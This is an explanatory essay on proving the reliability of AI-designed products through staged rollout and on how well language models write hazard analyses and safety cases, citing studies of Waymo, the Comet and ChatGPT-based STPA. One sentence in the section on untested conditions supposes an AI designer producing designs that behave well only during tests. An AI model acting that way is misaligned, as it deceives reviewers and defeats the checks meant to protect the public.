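A city that watches ten brackets for a year and sees no failures can't rule out that a quarter of such brackets would fail in a typical year. Most people would probably think the pilot is stronger evidence of safety than it is.

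The same formula can guide how fast to expand. After n unit-years without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. A stage ten times as large could then have about 3/n × 10n = 30 failures, whether the step is from 100 unit-years to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Doubling the scale each time would limit this to about six failures. A city that can't accept 30 falling lamps must expand more slowly or make each failure harmless, for example by adding a steel cable to catch the lamp.

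This reasoning assumes that a bracket is no more likely to fail in its tenth year than in its first. Without that assumption, observing a thousand brackets for one year is not equivalent to observing one bracket for a thousand years.

### Failures too rare to test for

The most frequently quoted requirement for an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even a critical system that only just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

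If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5% gives t ≈ 3/λ, so demonstrating a rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours takes about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours. One unit would have to run for some 340,000 years, or 10,000 units for 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA similarly calculated that if a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

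These targets are still in use. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed a software architect for driver-assistance systems who aims for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Confirming that rate by use alone would take about eight years without a failure in 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day.

Fixing faults as they appear tends to bring diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain are harder to find. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault,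 so a cautious engineer would want another long run without failures after each repair. If an AI system revises a design every few minutes, it may therefore make test evidence out of date as fast as people collect it.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers in the United States. Those drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the self-driving cars killed no one, they would have to travel 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If they killed people at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

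Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the first figure. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after being hit by another car. This death counts because the human rate includes deaths regardless of who was to blame. Even if it was the only death, the same calculation would now require about 435 million miles.

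The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, studied 50 million earlier miles and found 81% fewer, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Clubic adds that Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

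The IIHS comparison also depended on which crashes were counted. Robotaxi companies have to report almost any contact, while human drivers often report nothing after a scrape. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the researchers judged that people would probably have told the police about only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined from several companies. Without this adjustment, the cars would have looked much worse than they were.

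Waymo collected these miles with passengers and pedestrians already exposed to the risk. It says it uses a safety case to judge whether the cars are ready, and uses the road data as a check afterwards. That order is hard to avoid when failures are very rare. Littlewood and Strigini write that even if engineers built a system as reliable as the airliner requirement demands, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

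Regulators have dealt with this partly by asking for good practice and documentation instead. The aviation industry's guidance on software did so, and set no numerical limit on errors on the grounds that no available method could support one. *Design for Validation* quotes an official of the British Civil Aviation Authority who admitted that his agency could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software, although it had certified the aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini think good practice provides far less assurance than is needed.

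It is better to avoid needing such an extreme figure where engineers can arrange it. An emergency shutdown system in a reactor may have to act only once in several years, and testers can simulate thousands of emergencies. Under British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, assessors were never to assume that software of this kind fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure, and a separate mechanism of a different type can cover the remaining risk. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring reliability is feasible for some software, though probably not all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

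### How earlier evidence shortens testing

Engineers rarely begin with no idea how reliable a new part will be. Bayesian statistics offers a way to count what they already know. It starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with each result. Littlewood and Strigini show that for someone with no prior view at all,

chance of t more hours without a failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the length of the clean record so far. Such a person should give even odds that the next failure-free stretch will last as long as the first. If the next stage is ten times longer, the chance of getting through it without a failure is only 1 in 11.

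Earlier evidence reduces the amount of testing needed. In the simplest version, engineers count it as b failure-free unit-years and add these to the n failure-free unit-years from testing. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate then falls from 3/n to 3/(b + n). To show that no more than 1 in 1,000 brackets fails each year, the city would need 3,000 failure-free unit-years. If experience with very similar brackets counts as 2,000, the city needs only 1,000 more from testing.

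This can save years of testing, but someone has to justify the figure of 2,000. The higher the reliability engineers want to claim, the more the claim depends on that judgement. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, people who test for 1,000 hours and want to claim a typical life of a million hours must more or less believe the million-hour figure before they start testing.

A record can also mislead if the new design is too different from the old ones. The record of human-designed brackets reflects their designers' habits, such as adding spare thickness, using familiar joints and making small changes from one model to the next. Spare thickness protects against loads that nobody thought of. An optimised bracket may have little of this thickness, which made the old ones reliable. The standard tests may also suit it poorly, because engineers developed them after seeing how conventional brackets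 fail.

Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the new bracket is like the old ones, which almost never fail, but sees a 10% chance that its shape causes a weakness that breaks 5% of brackets a year. After 50 unit-years without a failure, the chance of that weakness drops below 1%, because at least one bracket that weak would probably have broken by then. But if the suspected weakness breaks only 1 bracket in 1,000 each year, the same 50 unit-years reduce its probability from 10% to about 9.6%. A pilot can therefore quickly resolve doubt about common failures in an unfamiliar design, but it barely reduces doubt about rare ones.

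An AI designer's past successes give only limited confidence in its next design. Assuming no prior knowledge of a method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again after n successes in n attempts at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If all four of LEAP 71's engines count as successes, the chance that a fifth will succeed is 5/6, or 83%. This estimate may be too high, because companies tend to publicise their successes and because the method changed. LEAP 71's chief executive, Josefine Lissner, explains in 3D ADEPT's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests 3D printed aerospike engine* that her team extended Noyron's physics to handle the aerospike.

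Engineers can rely on more of an old design's track record if they change less of the design. An AI system could keep the proven alloy and bolts and alter only the arm of the bracket, and the city could then concentrate its tests on the arm. The city would still have to test the whole bracket, because strengthening one part can shift strain to another part that wasn't designed to take it.

### The Comet and other slow failures

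The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to deal with possible causes. Flights resumed in March, although nobody had found the actual cause. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

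Investigators then put a complete Comet in a tank of water and pumped the cabin pressure up and down to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including the real flights the aircraft had already made. Each flight had stretched the metal skin slightly, and a fatigue crack had grown from the corner of a window. The two lost aircraft had made about 1,290 and 900 flights.

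De Havilland had tested for this kind of damage. In its trials, a section of cabin lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles. But engineers had earlier loaded that section to about twice the normal pressure to check its strength. This probably stretched the metal at the corners and made it more resistant to cracking, so the section outlasted the aircraft it represented.

A long limited release would not have been a good remedy, because passengers would have been aboard when the first crack reached its limit. Manufacturers can instead test a specimen with the same history as the units they sell, and keep its simulated use well ahead of the oldest unit in service. For the lamp bracket, a machine could apply 25 years of wind loads in a few weeks. Corrosion is harder to speed up realistically, so the city would also need regular inspections and a retirement age. Accelerated testing works less well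 for software, which has no obvious equivalent of a heavier load.

The Comet also illustrates why a stopping rule should require investigators to reproduce the cause of a failure before use resumes. Plausible repairs are a poor substitute, especially when the next failure could kill everyone on board.

### Conditions that never arose

A long trial can still miss the conditions that matter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give examples in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations,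 apparently because its developers hadn't expected conversations to last more than a few turns.

Results that combine many places can hide the same problem. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers overall, but 4% more often in Austin. A local difference may be due to chance or to something about the streets, and nobody can tell which from an average over several cities.

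The most direct remedy is to approve a design only for the conditions in which it has worked. A bracket piloted in a mild coastal city would need another pilot before anyone used it somewhere with ice storms. Testers should also look for hard cases instead of waiting for them, and sensors can warn when a unit is outside the conditions it was tested in. Understanding why a design works can help people predict how it will behave beyond those conditions. None of these measures protects against a design that behaves well only during tests, which is a danger when the designer is more capable than its reviewers.

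### One flaw in every unit

The arithmetic for clean records assumed that units fail independently. But a design flaw is present in every copy, and an outside event may trigger it in all of them at once. If each of 1,000 units has a 0.3% chance of failing in a year and the causes are separate, the owner should expect about three failures a year. If a single trigger disables them all, the average is the same, but it comes from a 0.3% chance of losing all 1,000 together. A clean year with 1,000 units is also only one trial of whether such a trigger occurs, and one clean trial can't rule out a yearly chance as high as 95%.

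Before 1990, American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, according to Littlewood and Strigini. On 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance network largely failed for about nine hours. The company had recently installed the same new software on all 114 of its main switches. When one switch recovered from a minor fault, its messages caused neighbouring switches to reset, and those switches then caused others to reset.

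Keeping several different designs in service limits the damage, but by less than it would if the designs failed independently. Butler and Finelli describe a system of three separately written programs that vote on each output, so that it fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each program fails once in 10⁵ hours and the failures are independent, the system should fail only about three times in 10¹⁰ hours. But the programmers may have made similar mistakes. If joint failures actually occurred once in 10⁷ hours, over 300 times as often, testers could run the system for 100 years and would probably still see none.

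John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that using different versions improves reliability, though experts disagree about how much. AI may make independence harder, because two cities that buy different brackets could be relying on the same AI model.

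Owners can also guard against shared flaws by installing updates in batches, keeping the previous version ready, and choosing a backup that works on a different principle. For example, a safety cable can catch a lamp regardless of why its bracket broke.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Starting small limits harm only if a small trial can do little harm and people can stop it in time. Chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants introduced around 1930, would have passed every stage. They were neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike the gases they replaced, and they worked as well in a million refrigerators as in one. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. By then a large amount was already in the air, and some of these gases last for about a century. The harm depended on the total quantity released and appeared long after the decision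 to expand their use.

An organism that reproduces would be a harder case for staged testing. If an AI system designed a microbe to break down plastic, a pilot in one pond could have the same consequences as general use, because the microbe might spread from the pond, and withdrawing the product from sale would not remove microbes that had already spread.

Developers therefore have to get the important evidence before the first release. They can test the microbe in sealed tanks and design it to die without a nutrient that doesn't occur in nature. But the same statistics apply to the containment, and 300 trials without an escape are still consistent with up to a 1% chance of escape per trial. For some designs, no trial outside containment is small enough to be safe, and the remaining question is whether to take the risk at all.

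### Slow adoption and competition

Despite these gaps, staged adoption can reveal mistakes that review and simulation can miss, such as an error in the specification or one that reviewers and software share, because it tests the design in the world where people will use it. It also doesn't require anyone to explain why the design works, which makes it especially useful for opaque designs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI already spreads slowly where errors are dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk assessment, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of driving could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this pattern to continue in high-consequence uses, often because regulators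 enforce it.

The history of self-driving cars supports them, but it gives less reason for confidence about products that regulators watch less closely. The software company that doubled its merged pull requests per engineer in ten months had no regulator setting its pace. Adoption may also have been slow in the past partly because products took so long to develop. When software can take a rocket engine from specification to ignition in three weeks, testing becomes most of the schedule, and a company in a hurry will try to shorten it.

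Competition adds to the pressure to shorten testing when customers can't tell how thoroughly a product was tested. A manufacturer that tests a bracket for two years may lose the market to one that tests for two months, and any fatigue cracks the shorter test missed might not appear until a decade later. Price competition had a similar effect on the FIU bridge, whose reviewer accepted a much lower fee and a shorter deadline. A voluntary promise to test slowly is hard to keep under this pressure. A legal minimum for testing that applies to every seller is more reliable, as is liability that lasts as long as the product, provided the seller will still exist to pay.

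Longer stages would also lead to more deaths if they delayed a car that is safer than human drivers. More than 32,000 people died on American roads in 2013. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend rules that change as evidence accumulates, and new ways of demonstrating safety. For such rules to work, regulators need good data during the expansion as well as before it. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warns that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor robotaxis as they spread on a large scale.

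## How good AI-written hazard analyses are

Staged testing finds hazards by letting things go wrong on a small scale, so it doesn't help when even one failure would be too many. Engineers therefore also analyze a design for hazards before anyone uses it. Language models can now write such a hazard analysis in minutes, and researchers have begun to measure how much of the output is right, but they know far less about what it leaves out.

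### Four methods applied to a water heater

In an electric water heater, a controller reads a thermometer and switches a heating element on and off to hold the tank at a chosen temperature. A separate cut-out disconnects the element if the water gets much too hot. The hazard is water leaving the tank at more than 90°C, which could scald someone badly.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists each part of a system, the ways it can fail, and what each failure does to the rest of the system. For example, if the thermometer reads 20 degrees too low, the controller will make the water 20 degrees too hot. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

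A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which is common in the chemical industry, starts from the flows. A team of experts goes through the pipes and vessels, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature to describe deviations from the intended operation. For example, "reverse flow" at the heater's inlet would mean hot water flowing back into the cold supply. The team records possible causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation.

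A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. Scalding water leaves the tank only if the heating element stays on and the cut-out fails. The element stays on if its switch sticks, the thermometer reads low, or the software is wrong. Suppose the element has a 1 in 100 chance of staying on in a given year, and the cut-out fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed. The chance of the accident is then 1 in 100,000 a year, as long as no single cause, such as limescale, produces both failures.

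System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at MIT, starts from control. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe its four steps:

1. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the controllers, the commands these give and the feedback they receive.
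3. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The dangerous cases are "unsafe control actions".
4. They look for reasons why each unsafe control action might happen.

STPA can find accidents in which nothing breaks. Suppose the thermometer sits in the outlet pipe. When nobody is drawing water, the pipe cools, the thermometer correctly reports a low temperature, and the controller keeps heating a tank that is already hot. An FMEA that covered only broken parts would miss this.

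The work of hazard analysis grows quickly. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe ones and 320 scenarios that could cause them. Liang and Sin (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* that HAZOP is also laborious because it depends on long meetings of experts.

A language model can list hazards very cheaply. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. For less than $2 they got a list of 1,159 hazards, including some they had not anticipated, such as the app sending people into ecologically sensitive areas. But many entries overlapped. The researchers merged them into 50 distinct hazards with the model's help, and people had to supervise the merging. Deciding which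 entries are true, and which of those matter, is now the most demanding part of the job.

### What the accuracy studies measured

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tested ChatGPT, as it was in January 2023, on three versions of a water heater like the one above, but without the cut-out. They asked it 78 questions, such as whether opening the inlet valve too early could bring the outgoing water above 90°C. The researchers, both experienced STPA users, then marked every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

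They found something useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%. Many answers must have contained both, so the 64% isn't an accuracy rate. For example, ChatGPT correctly answered that opening the valve early would not overheat the water, but wrongly added that the flow of cold water into the tank has no effect on the temperature of the water leaving it. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, though even that one was a simple system consisting of a tank with valves and a secondary feedback loop.

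The researchers wrote all the questions themselves by working through STPA's guide words, so the experiment did not show whether ChatGPT would have produced them. They also told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events. Without that instruction, it had suggested some, such as the tank freezing.

A 2024 experiment by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas used GPT-4, a more capable model. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions GPT-4 produced. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (2024), Thomas, a co-author of the STPA handbook, gave ChatGPT the handbook and asked it to analyse a satellite. At first, none of the hazards it listed met the handbook's definition. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as scalding water leaving the tank. A broken thermometer is only one possible cause, so replacing it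 does not remove the hazard.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of the whole control structure and report high accuracy. But their standard for accuracy was fairly easy to meet. Their engineer counted an entry as wrong if the model had made it up or if it was unrelated to the system, so an unimportant entry could still count as correct. The test case also came from the public STPA handbook, so the model may have seen the published answers during training.

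The choice of measure matters even more in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same plant diagram and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini, and compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert version, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. A worksheet can evidently match an expert's vocabulary and layout even when most of its scenarios are invalid.

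The safeguards in these worksheets were also mostly procedures, such as telling an operator to check something. Engineers generally prefer physical safeguards where possible, because a device such as a relief valve still works when the operator is busy.

Other studies reach similar conclusions about models working alone. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses of ChatGPT and Gemini. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to analyse the hazards of a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They judged ChatGPT inadequate without human intervention, but thought a carefully designed collaboration between the model and people might outperform human experts. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language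 Models*, compared model-written hazard analyses and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers, and recommended the models as an aid to engineers, not a replacement.

### Putting numbers on hazards

Models seem to be worse at rating hazards than at listing them. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, 2025) tested how well ChatGPT could list failures, fill in FMEA tables and suggest remedies for six consumer products. According to Siddique's summary, ChatGPT did adequately on the creative part but had difficulty with numerical risk.

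An FMEA multiplies its scores, which makes such errors worse. Suppose the correct scores for a failure are 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 5 for difficulty of detection, whose product is 90. A model that is wrong by two points on each might give 7, 4 and 7, for a product of 196. The failure would move far up the list, and the team would spend its time on it instead of on a more dangerous one.

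Tool builders disagree about how much risk scoring to leave to a language model. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes an assistant that makes a first estimate of each hazard's severity and probability, then calculates how reliable the safeguards need to be. Raeisdanaei and colleagues doubt that a language model can reason well about severity, and use theirs only to ask what could go wrong. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) would let a model propose a score for an expert to consider, but they warn that a score without its assumptions can mislead reviewers.

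Their caution seems right, because a reviewer can check a proposed hazard by thinking about the heater but usually needs failure records to check a proposed probability. Diemert and Weber also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to use "no" and "unlikely" interchangeably, even though the two must have different meanings in a fault tree.

### Whether newer models do better

Most of these results come from models that are well out of date. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.8, one of the newest models in this research. The paper's tool carries out STPA and creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of error. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This stops the model from skipping a combination, but only for controllers in the diagram, which the model also drafts. If the diagram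 of the water heater leaves out the plumber who might bypass a troublesome cut-out, the tool will not create any entries for him.

The team then had the tool analyse itself. Opus 4.8, paired with the older Sonnet 4, came up with 26 of the 29 principles that the team had set for tools of this kind, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. A weaker pair came up with 15. This suggests that more capable models do better, but a program scored the output by searching for certain patterns of words. The team also compared the output with its own list, so the result is weak evidence of how many hazards the tool would miss in a brake or a pump.

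None of these studies tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, which redesigned the magnesium stent. The older models' low scores may underestimate what current models can do, but the problem may remain. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers published between 2023 and 2026, 26 of which only discussed ideas without fully implementing them. The tests of simple prompting found many of the same faults, including missed rare hazards, duplicates, unstated assumptions and weak remedies.

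These studies also mostly concern familiar products. Diemert and Weber chose a water heater partly because people can describe it in ordinary words that are likely to appear in a model's training data. A model trained on text about thousands of brackets could produce a good list of the ways conventional ones fail, and a reviewer might not notice that the list does not fit an AI-proposed bracket with an unfamiliar shape.

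### Why nobody can score completeness

The studies can measure how many of the hazards an AI lists are valid, but not what share of all the hazards it found, because no complete list exists for a new design. They can only look for missing hazards by comparing the AI's list with one written by an expert.

Experts' lists are an imperfect standard. Siddique argues that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, because they divide it up differently and remember different accidents. The right rating also depends on where people will use the product. An unexpected movement by a robot's arm may be minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of a person with dementia. A hazard that only the model lists may be an error or something the experts overlooked.

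*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* introduces a test with an answer key, made up of 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory situations, and reports that models are still far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work. A poor score on such a test is good evidence that a model misses known dangers, but no score would show that it finds unknown ones.

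Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend testing a model on unpublished or newly built cases, with experts preparing their own analysis for comparison. Old accidents are less suitable, even though investigators have established what went wrong, because the reports are probably in the model's training data.

Analysts can also estimate how many hazards are missing by using a method that biologists use to count animals they can't see. Suppose one analyst lists 40 genuine hazards, another works separately and lists 30, and 20 hazards appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's hazards, so she may have found about half of all of them, which puts the total at about 60. Together the two lists contain 50, so about 10 are probably missing. The estimate will be too low if the same hazards are hard for both analysts to see. The method also requires that neither analyst saw the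 other's list, so it doesn't apply when an engineer starts from an AI draft.

### How an AI draft could narrow the search

Siddique, an independent researcher in Ottawa, has built a model of what happens when engineers review an AI-written analysis instead of writing their own. The "competence shadow" in the title means the hazards that people fail to consider because of what the AI has put in front of them. It involves the automation bias that reviewers show elsewhere, but Siddique separates four mechanisms and gives each a number:

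- The draft sets the categories. If it deals with collisions and mechanical faults, a reviewer may not ask what happens when a confused patient ignores a warning. Siddique assumes that reviewers can still reach 80% of the possible hazards.
- Checking the draft takes up most of the time, because it is a clear task with visible progress. This leaves 30% of the effort for looking beyond it.
- Reviewers doubt a hazard that they found and the AI did not. They keep 70% of these.
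- Managers see how fast the AI works and shorten the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24, which leaves 60% of the time.

These numbers are illustrative. Siddique chose them as plausible and states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Multiplied together, they give

s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

where s is the share of the usual ability to find hazards that a reviewer keeps. If a person alone finds a share h of all hazards and the AI finds a share a, then the AI and one reviewer together find

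a + (1 − a) × s × h

Siddique sets h, the share of hazards an engineer finds alone, at 85% and a, the share the AI finds, at 65%. The reviewer then finds only about 9% of the hazards that the AI missed. Together, the AI and the reviewer find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 68% of the hazards, less than the 85% the engineer would have found alone.

Siddique compares this arrangement with three others:

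| Arrangement | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| A person works alone | 85% |
| The AI writes a draft and a person reviews it | 68% |
| People and the AI work separately, then someone merges the lists | 88% with three people, 84% with one |
| A person does the analysis and the AI only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| A person writes the analysis first, then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

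Siddique reports only the 88% figure for separate work, which depends on having three analysts. The same formula gives 84% for one analyst, which is the fair comparison with the other rows. That figure can't be right, because it is lower than the 85% for a person alone, and adding the AI's list to a person's list can't remove hazards the person found. The formula subtracts 12 percentage points for blind spots that people and the AI share, but the 85% already accounts for everything the person misses.

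There is another slip in the calculation of how good the AI would have to be for the AI-first arrangement to match a person alone. The condition is

a ≥ h × (1 − s) / (1 − s × h)

which comes to about 0.84. Siddique prints 0.74. An AI that found 74% of the hazards would bring the total to only about 76%, still well below 85%.

The advantage of human-first work depends heavily on an assumption about time. The 90% comes from

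0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65

where the person misses 15% of the hazards, the AI keeps 70% of its ability after seeing the person's list, and the person accepts 70% of its valid suggestions. Siddique writes that time pressure also affects the person's first attempt, but the formula leaves it out. If managers cut that person's hours by the same 40%, and the share of hazards found falls in proportion, the result drops from 90% to 67%, slightly below the AI-first figure. A company that adopts the human-first arrangement and shortens the schedule anyway may therefore gain nothing.

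The model also leaves out the effect of false hazards. In it, reviewers keep every valid entry in the AI's list and lose nothing by checking the rest. If only a third of the entries are valid, as in the best case in the HAZOP study, sorting them could take much of the time that human-first work is supposed to protect.

The percentages are therefore no basis for choosing between the other arrangements, but the argument about AI-first work is useful because it is testable. With Siddique's values for h and a, AI-first work would match working alone only if the reviewer kept about two-thirds of the normal ability to find missing hazards. An experiment could measure that share by giving some engineers a draft with known gaps and others a blank page.

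Some evidence from another field suggests that AI help can leave people worse off. Siddique cites a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. On a task chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities, the consultants who used it did 19 percentage points worse. The experiment did not separate the four mechanisms or involve hazards, so it supports the general worry more than it supports the numbers.

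In the meantime, a sensible precaution is for engineers to write and save their own list of hazards before opening the AI's. This takes little effort, and the two lists can then be used to estimate the number of missing hazards, as described above. Many tools instead start with the AI's list. The Fraunhofer IKS assistant requires engineers to approve the description of the system and then remove duplicate and irrelevant hazards from a generated list. These checkpoints are good at catching wrong entries, but engineers who are busy correcting a list may not think of hazards missing from it.

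Siddique notes that two FMEA tables can look identical even though engineers thought hard about one and only edited the other. Assessors should therefore ask which hazards came from people, which came from the AI, and who had seen what at the time.

### Safety cases and the value of writing them

A hazard analysis feeds into the safety case. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so companies have a reason to automate the writing.

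People can also write long safety cases without thinking through the hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had led work on a safety case for the Nimrod, finished the year before, and Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the accident found that the safety case had missed this danger. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

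Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, says that people sometimes produce a good assurance case (a broader term for a safety case) despite struggling and sometimes because of it. AI would help where the struggle is only an obstacle. But if an engineer would discover a gap in the design while trying to explain it, a program that writes a smooth explanation removes that chance. Bloomfield nevertheless expects automation to spread. He suggests that engineers should have to justify using AI for now, and may in future have to justify not using it.

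NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that language models can do this in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They found 14 works that proposed having models write arguments, translate them into formal logic, or look for "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might be wrong. Only eight tested whether the idea was effective.

Four of the works quizzed a model on facts, such as the elements in a standard diagram of an argument. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals on the internet. Six works checked whether a model could reproduce defeaters or parts of arguments that people had written. One of them gave a model 58 claims about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and the model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found. But the examples were older than the models,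 so the models may have learned them in training. The examples were also small academic exercises that lacked most of the detail required to certify an aircraft.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies had not shown the models to be effective and that the tools remain experimental. Evidence of effectiveness was lacking as of May 2025, but that doesn't prove models can't do the work. Their other objections would apply even if models scored better on tests. They argue that thinking is the hard part of a safety argument, so automating the typing may save little, and that people may be worse at supervising a model than at writing an argument themselves. They also suggest that if models are useful because they have absorbed common defeaters, a printed checklist of defeaters might help engineers just as much.

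Parasoft, which sells testing tools for safety-critical software, disagrees with the NASA researchers' caution. It says models are useful for drafting such documents as long as developers restrict them to sources that people can verify. That restriction would help stop a model from citing a test that never took place, but it would not show that the engineers had run the right tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in a roadmap for AI safety that Graydon and Lehman quote, also foresees software generating the documents that support certification.

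### The dispute over nuclear licensing documents

Nuclear developers have a particularly strong motive to automate their paperwork. The American company NuScale has said that its application for approval of a small reactor design was about 12,000 pages long, took more than two million hours of work and cost over $500 million. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set an 18-month deadline for deciding on applications to build and operate new reactors, which adds pressure on the people who write and read these applications.

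In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, announced that it would use a Microsoft system to draft the engineering and safety reports that applicants submit. The laboratory and Microsoft described the system as a way to assemble documents from existing material, with people checking the results. A month earlier, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues at the same laboratory examined how measuring a model's uncertainty could help the nuclear industry interpret its output, in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025). Checkers could use such a measure to find the weakest passages, but it would not help them find errors in passages where the model's measured uncertainty was low.

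The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of AI companies, attacked these plans in its November 2025 report *Fission for Algorithms*. Its main objection is close to that of the NASA researchers. In licensing, engineers work out why a plant is safe, and the documents record their reasoning. Drafting the documents automatically could therefore produce an application that looks complete although nobody has done the reasoning. The institute also warns that checkers may miss small errors in fluent text.

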